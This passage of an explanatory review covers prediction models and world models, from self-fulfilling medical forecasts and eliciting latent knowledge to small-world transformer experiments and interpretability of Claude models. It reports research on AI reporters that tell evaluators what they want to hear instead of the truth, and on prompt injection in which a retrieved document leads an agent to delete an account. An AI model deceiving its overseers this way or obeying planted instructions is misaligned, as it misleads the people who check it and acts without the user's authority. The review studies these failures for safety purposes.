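A forecast can also change what happens to the people it concerns. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that treats everyone with end-stage cancer with palliative radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it helps most.

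Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 30 to 50 per cent in the first group and makes no difference in the second. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

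| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. Its original forecasts were correct for patients who received radiotherapy. The hospital needed to know what would happen to patients who didn't receive it, and the old records contained none.

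Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC can't fall in cases like this, where a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment harms no group, and only patients with good forecasts continue to receive it. The proof covers forecasts based on a single yes-or-no characteristic, and it holds however accurate the model was on the historical data. Accuracy can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give preventive drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the forecasts look worse. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

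In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a change, because the model forecasts 50 per cent survival for a group in which only 30 per cent now survive. But calibration also fails when doctors successfully prevent the outcomes a model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes of any group. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. Retraining can also hide the harm, because if the hospital updated the model with the new records, its forecast for fast-growing tumours would fall to 30 per cent and become correct.

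Such an error can last a long time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) discusses a model that rules out ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a low predicted chance of survival. If these patients include stem-cell transplant recipients, nobody will notice when better equipment could save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but this requires knowing which outcomes were influenced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) wrote in a preprint of their paper that the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

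### What a model knows and what it reports

A predictor may also forecast something slightly different from what people care about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that predicts what cameras will show and picks the action expected to produce the most happy people. Even if it predicted the footage perfectly, it could pick an action that makes people look happy on camera when they are not.

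To predict the footage that well, the system would need some representation of the events behind it, including any tampering with the cameras. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied how to train a system to report such information truthfully, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

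In their example, a vault contains a diamond, and a predictor forecasts the video from the vault's camera. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the predictor's internal activity. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, determines from the predictor's internal activity whether the diamond is there. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

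| Event in the vault | Camera picture | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters score the same wherever people can check the answer. They give different answers when the thief uses the screen, but the people grading those answers are fooled in that case too.

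The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). One proposal imagines a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the last two attempts, whereas the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise sudden switches. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them is a tiny change in the predictor's internal activity but can reverse the truthful answer, so the direct translator would switch suddenly as well.

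Favouring simple reporters may not help either, because if the predictor's model of the world is enormous and unfamiliar, translating it could be more complicated than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a failure for every method it had thought of. It was looking for worst cases, and said these "may or may not come up in practice". It suspected that better data would not be enough and that training would have to take the model's internal structure into account.

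A theorem now supports that suspicion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if all the feedback is correct, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that accurately reports its beliefs. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly reward correct answers about it. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can behave identically in training, in which case feedback on behaviour doesn't favour either one.

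The agents in this theorem adapt perfectly to every change in their environment, like those in Richens and Everitt's theorem, so they have causal knowledge, but the difficulty is getting them to report it. The theorem only rules out certainty. It does not show that dishonest agents are likely, and training might favour honest ones for some other reason. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal activity.

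### Permission that is missing from the input

Sometimes neither the model nor its input contains the information an agent needs. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that this is normal for agents that send messages, spend money or delete files. A model can learn from labelled examples to recognise text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for a crime. But whether an action is harmful may depend on what the user has authorised. The command to delete account 7731 looks the same whether the user wanted it or a stranger planted the request in a document the agent retrieved.

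Li and Zhao express this as the condition that auth(a), the authority that action a uses, must lie within A, the authority the user has granted. They argue that because A is missing from the text the model reads, training on inputs and outputs can teach only the surface features that tend to go with permission or its absence, not restraint.

The simplest form of the argument is easy to prove. Suppose a model receives exactly the same text in two equally common situations, but the user has authorised the deletion in only one of them. A model that must either delete or refuse will be wrong half the time, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. A perfect predictor would give a probability of one half that the deletion was authorised.

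In one of the attacks that Li and Zhao cite, a retrieved document asks the agent to demonstrate account deletion in a quality test. The original model refused, but a version trained to reject planted instructions carried out the deletion in 78 per cent of such attacks. The attacks contained none of the wording it had learned to associate with danger, which supports the claim that the defensive training taught the model to recognise surface features. But the original model's refusal counts against the stronger claim that restraint can't be learned at all, because it shows that the text contained some evidence about authority.

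In practice, an agent's input often includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the source of each document. An agent that predicts better can use this evidence more fully. It can also soundly estimate how likely it is to have permission, which helps it decide when to ask the user, who then supplies the missing fact.

When the input doesn't settle the matter and the agent doesn't ask, protection has to come from somewhere else. Li and Zhao propose a separate program that checks every action against its record of what the user has allowed. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model predicts, but somebody has to specify the permissions, which Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem for open-ended tasks.

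### Using a predictor only to predict

Several of these dangers arise when a system searches for actions with good predicted results. Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning predictors, in the mathematical sense, instead. They treat a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, and the language model predicts what else would be observed in a world that contains it. For example, a user could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. The output would be a prediction of what the researcher would produce, rather than the option a predictor rated highest.

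They considered this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, mainly because predicting well is a simple goal, and training is more likely to produce a system that pursues exactly that goal than a more complicated one. They also assume that the system makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without choosing early outputs that would make later ones easier to predict.

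Conditioning can also be dangerous. A user can specify that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is there. The model also has to infer why the specified observation occurred. If the prompt contains a brilliant solution to a hard problem, the most likely author may be another AI system, possibly a malign one, and an accurate prediction of what that system would write next could be as harmful as its actual output. Hubinger and colleagues also say that if people know only that a model was trained to predict, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", since it could behave in any way in unfamiliar conditions. They were unsure whether their account fits models fine-tuned with human feedback, as today's assistants are.

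Yoshua Bengio wants to train a safer predictor from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the training data to separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims, which take the form "this source said that". The predictor must estimate whether the claims are true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial hypotheses and the data. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens when people use its answers, which is what "disinterested" means here. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

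Their theorem concerns dangerous predictors, those that would raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem groups predictors into bands of nearly equal loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Low loss alone does not make R small, because a dangerous predictor can have the same loss as a safe one.

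The proof takes a few lines once one assumes that C exists. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They expect R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm would require a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

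The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and real errors probably aren't. A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so one mistaken generalisation, such as treating warm encouragement as never manipulative, could produce most of the 10,000 errors at once. The relevant share would then be the share of predictors that generalise this way, which might not be small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. The calculation about rare manipulative conversations suggests that some harmful errors do lie in such directions.

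Bengio and colleagues' design does deal openly with self-fulfilling forecasts. The predictor has to estimate what would happen if the system released a particular forecast, and the released forecast should remain correct after people act on it. Sometimes more than one forecast meets this condition. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is above 40 per cent. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, a forecast of 50 per cent leads to treatment and is correct, while a forecast of 30 per cent leads to no treatment and is also correct. Because both forecasts are accurate, the design leaves the choice to explicit rules that people can inspect and that are separate from the predictor.

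The theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would happen. If the data leave it open whether an action is harmful, an honest posterior will be uncertain, and the guardrail can withhold the answer. This is an advantage over a predictor that settles on one explanation of the data. But if the data contain little evidence of a hazard, the posterior may give it a very low probability, and the guardrail will let the answer through. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and accept that after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions.

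## Experiments on small models trained in worlds with known rules

Researchers study small networks trained in artificial worlds, such as board games, street maps and simulated solar systems. Because they know the rules, they can calculate the true state of the world at every step and compare it with the network's internal activity. This comparison is hard to make for a language model in an ordinary conversation, because nobody can write down the conversation's true state. Researchers can also set up situations that never occur in the training data, or retrain the network with one thing changed. Most of these networks are transformers that learn to predict the next token, as large language models do, but the tokens are moves, turns or positions instead of words.

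### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player normally needs to know who owns each disc to work out which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still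 only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. A more flexible probe, which was a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. For an altered board with ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the change. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. Othello-GPT had therefore learned a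 world model from prediction alone, and could use it in positions unlike any in its training data.

The earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the network represents its world in different terms from those the probe was trained on.

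The network's internal representation of the board did not explain everything it did. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network probably combines a world model with heuristics. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

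### Legal moves and a map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network that is always right about which tokens can come next has fully recovered the rules of its world. But a network can be right almost always and may still have recovered almost none of them. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

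They therefore proposed two tests that extend further ahead. In the compression test, two sequences of moves lead to the same state, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the network should accept continuations that are legal only in the first state after the first sequence and reject them after the second.

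They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as N or SW. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. For all three, nearly 100 per cent of the top predictions were legal turns. The transformer trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations. But it passed the compression test only 10 per cent of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed only 50 per cent of the time.

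Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map.

Finally, they tested how the network handled detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

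| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route training data averaged about 40 tokens per ride. At that length, replacing 1 per cent of turns leaves about two thirds of rides with no detour. Since 69 per cent of rides were valid, the network seems to have failed on almost every ride that had a detour. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent robust to every such change must have a causal model, but this network was robust to hardly any.

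The random-walk network did far better, perhaps because its training data included taxis in many unusual places. The researchers found a similar difference with Othello. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves, the network trained on random games still produced valid games 97 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for one trained on championship games. The random data sets were also much larger, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety.

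### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use these patterns to read the taxi's position correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

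The network also used this map. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with that of another one near the destination, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new position. They also inserted an intersection's pattern and then gave the network a turn. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

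The errors occurred mostly because the network misidentified the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap, which is called superposition. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger than the true one, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the states in the test used to draw the map.

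Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent in the map-drawing test. Success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

On this evidence, the strange map in the 2024 result came from a network that had learned the streets well but sometimes lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so a network that has lost track of its position often makes a legal turn anyway. This makes the network more robust, but also makes the error harder to detect from its turns.

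The reinterpretation applies only to the random-walk network. In the network trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably read the taxi's position at 13 per cent of intersections, and in the varying-traffic network at 17 per cent. All three networks predicted legal turns almost perfectly on familiar rides, but only the random-walk network had a good map.

A good map was not enough for reliable driving, since 28 per cent of rides in the severe detour test still failed after the correction. A developer would need to know the cause of these failures, because a network that hasn't learned the streets needs different data, while one that fails to track its position may need practice on long, difficult rides.

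### What a network learns from a few new examples

People often fine-tune a trained network for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses its supposed world model when it learns the new task. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. Someone who has learned Newton's mechanics, for example, will generalise from a few observations in ways that fit it. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, although it examines the network's answers and not its internal activity.

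The simplest world is a row of five positions. A counter starts at position 1, and each token moves it one position right or left, or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right, right" ends at position 4.

The researchers toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They then have it label other sequences, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. The labels are arbitrary, so no single set of answers has to be correct, but a network that generalises by position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place.

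The first measure, respecting state, is how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same label. The second, distinguishing state, is how often sequences that end in different states get different labels. Both are needed because a network that labels everything 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states. A network that bases its labels on the last token would often give different labels to "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay", which end in the same state, so it would score badly on respecting state. Vafa and colleagues scale the results so that 1 is perfect.

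A transformer whose predicted moves were always legal in the five-position world scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. In Othello, where 99.9 per cent of its top predictions were legal, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored higher on both measures, at 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board. The trained network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves, much as the taxi network produced similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns.

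But pretraining did help with some new tasks that depended on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained transformer to report whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. The low scores therefore mean that the network did not reliably use the board as the basis for generalising from a few examples, not that it had learned nothing about the board.

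### Orbits without gravity

In their best-known experiment, modeled on the history of Kepler and Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions of planets moving around a sun. The training data was 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the transformer's R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) was above 0.9999.

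The state in this world consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and the predictions for the remaining points were poor.

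To find out what law the network was following, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula in each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time from the forces produced by a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

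When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass hardly affects its orbit, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path while experiencing different forces. The network therefore could not have inferred the forces from orbital data alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the symbolic regression by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so two values are more than enough to work out the rest if one knows the law, but the network still failed.

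### How design choices turned Kepler into Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token is represented by random numbers at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

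The trained network had only partly learned the bins' coordinates. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its representations of the bins, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

In a simpler world of points moving back and forth, they measured how the quality of the spatial map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

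1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the error in the map about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data cuts it by slightly more than half. Using fewer bins therefore reduces this error, but makes each position less precise.

The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network based new predictions on its earlier ones, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data they tried.

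The improved network still didn't learn Newton's physics when it had the last 100 positions as input. Linear probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the network with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. The network was using Kepler's approach of fitting a curve to the orbit so far and continuing it. When it had only the last two positions as input, the probes could read the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

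Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. If r(t) is the planet's position at step t, a is its acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between steps, then approximately

r(t+1) = 2r(t) − r(t−1) + a Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line. Suppose a planet in a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing straight would take it to (1.020, 0.199). With Liu and colleagues' units and time step, gravity pulls it 0.040 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so calculating the pull is the natural way to predict the next position.

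This experiment shows that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent gravitational forces without being given the formula. But Liu and colleagues had to choose a short context with Newton's law in mind, and the networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately. The researchers think this is because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would have chosen one that fits a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did, rather than one that represents forces.

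The Newtonian network is also less general than Newton's law. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass, and two positions reveal a planet's speed but not the mass of the sun pulling on it. If the sun lost half its mass, the network would therefore continue to predict the old force. Li and colleagues had tested by intervention whether their network used the Othello board it represented, but Liu and colleagues did not run a similar test on the forces.

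### An opponent that searches for errors

Inputs that make a network fail may rarely come up by chance, but an opponent can search for them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* with 24 transformers trained on chess games. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

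Their opponent program plays white against the network and makes only legal moves. Before each move, it checks how the network would respond to every option and picks the one that makes the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each test begins from one of 1,000 openings.

The networks trained on the largest data sets predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. If errors occurred at random at those rates, a network that made 75 moves per game would break the rules in between about 1 and 17 per cent of games. But a network trained on 10 million random games broke the rules in 97 per cent of games against the searching opponent, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

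Extra training data reduced failures much more in ordinary play than under the attack. For networks trained to predict the next token in random games, increasing the number of games from 500,000 to 10 million cut the failure rate from 42 to 17 per cent when white made the moves the network predicted as most likely. Against the searching opponent, the rate fell only from 99.6 to 97.2 per cent.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in about 39 per cent of games against the same opponent when play started from openings in its training data. When play started after 60 random legal moves, which produced positions unlike those in human games, it failed in 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the network had appeared sound largely because it steered play towards familiar positions. It still failed less often than the network trained on random games,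 so the advantage of random data in Othello and the taxi study does not extend to every world.

The chess networks also contained information that they apparently did not use. In another attack, white chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. When this led the network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board decoded by the probe in 86 per cent of cases. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the decoded board had little influence on the network's moves. However, they decoded it only from the last layer. Li and colleagues had changed an Othello network's board representation across several layers and found a strong effect, so the chess networks may use a board representation in an earlier layer.

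The searching opponent has access to the network's probabilities. People trying to manipulate a chatbot usually lack such access, but they can still search by trial and error.

### From small worlds to large language models

Sutskever's claim that prediction can teach a network about the world behind its data holds in several of these experiments. Nobody gave Othello-GPT a board or the taxi network a map. But networks that predict familiar data equally well can have very different internal models, and which model a network learns depends on choices unrelated to its accuracy target. The data matter most clearly, but so do the form of the input, how much of the past the network sees, and the shape of the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

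A plausible explanation is that training corrects a faulty internal model only where the fault makes predictions worse. A network trained only on shortest routes can predict them almost as well without knowing the other streets. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, including accounts of mistakes, arguments and failed plans, so learning how things work improves their predictions more. Their training data also includes Newton's laws, which the orbit network's did not, so that network's failure is weak evidence about how well a language model understands physics.

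Two of the studies also tested large models, with mixed results. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fully determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets consistently only 21 per cent of the time. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, then asked for the force at the other 440. Most predictions were poor. However, the researchers tried only five solar systems and did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and current models are considerably more capable.

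Large models differ from these small networks in more than size. The small networks had to produce each move or position in a single pass, whereas a large model can reason in steps, write a simulation or check a move with a chess program. It may therefore give reliable answers even if its immediate predictions are unsound. But it also acts in a world where far more can go wrong than on a chessboard.

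The method itself is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to large models. All the tests compare a network with a world model that the researchers specified in advance, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Beckmann and colleagues also note that their taxi world has a finite number of states and completely predictable moves. There is no agreed list of the states a person's intentions can be in, and no rule that determines which reply is manipulative. To study how a large model handles intentions and manipulation, researchers have to look for the representations it has formed and intervene on them to test whether the model uses them.

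## What interpretability finds inside large language models

Interpretability research tries to work out how a network produces its answers. With a large language model, researchers have no board or street map to check their findings against, but they can study how the model is organised internally, which behavioural tests miss. Queloz and Beckmann point out that competence is a matter of what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding is a matter of how their mind is organised. Researchers can examine a neural network's organisation in far more detail than a brain's.

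### Information a model has and information it uses

Many researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use it to explain what a feature must do to resemble a human concept. It must respond to the bridge however the input presents it, as this one did across languages and even with images. It must respond most strongly to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. It must also affect what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described its physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge.

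A probe can establish the first two points, but the third requires an intervention. Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range shows only that the feature can affect the output. Replacing one concept with another at ordinary strength is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activity into a list of words. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. On a new text, the lens lists the words that the current activity makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them. The researchers also ran many experiments in which they swapped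 two concepts by exchanging the amounts of activity associated with the two words and leaving everything else unchanged.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming the language of each, and asked it to do several tasks with each passage. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task. The table gives the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
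|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

A probe for "Spanish" would have detected the language in all four tasks, but the model used this representation in only two. Continuing in Spanish required some information about the language, so the model must also represent that information in another form.

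The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no sign of a character count. The count appeared in the lens once the researchers asked the model for it. A failed search with the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

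*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates much of the original's computation using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others. The main path ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because this trace described the replacement model, they tested it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, found using a question about Oakland, made it answer Sacramento. Haiku was therefore reasoning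 in two steps, though a shortcut also contributed to the answer.

Anthropic later used the lens on 50 questions of this kind. One asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens showed it inside the model, and swapping it there for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens captures concepts only approximately, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model took a shortcut.

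A further test shows that a probe can pick up a lot of activity that has relatively little effect on the answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found the average pattern of activity associated with the unspoken step and split it into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. The first part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

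### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. For 36 + 59, it used two pathways at once. One estimated the size of the answer. In that pathway, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway used only the last digits. There, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5.

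The two pathways give the answer only when combined. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method works whenever the estimate is off by less than five, and here it is off by three.

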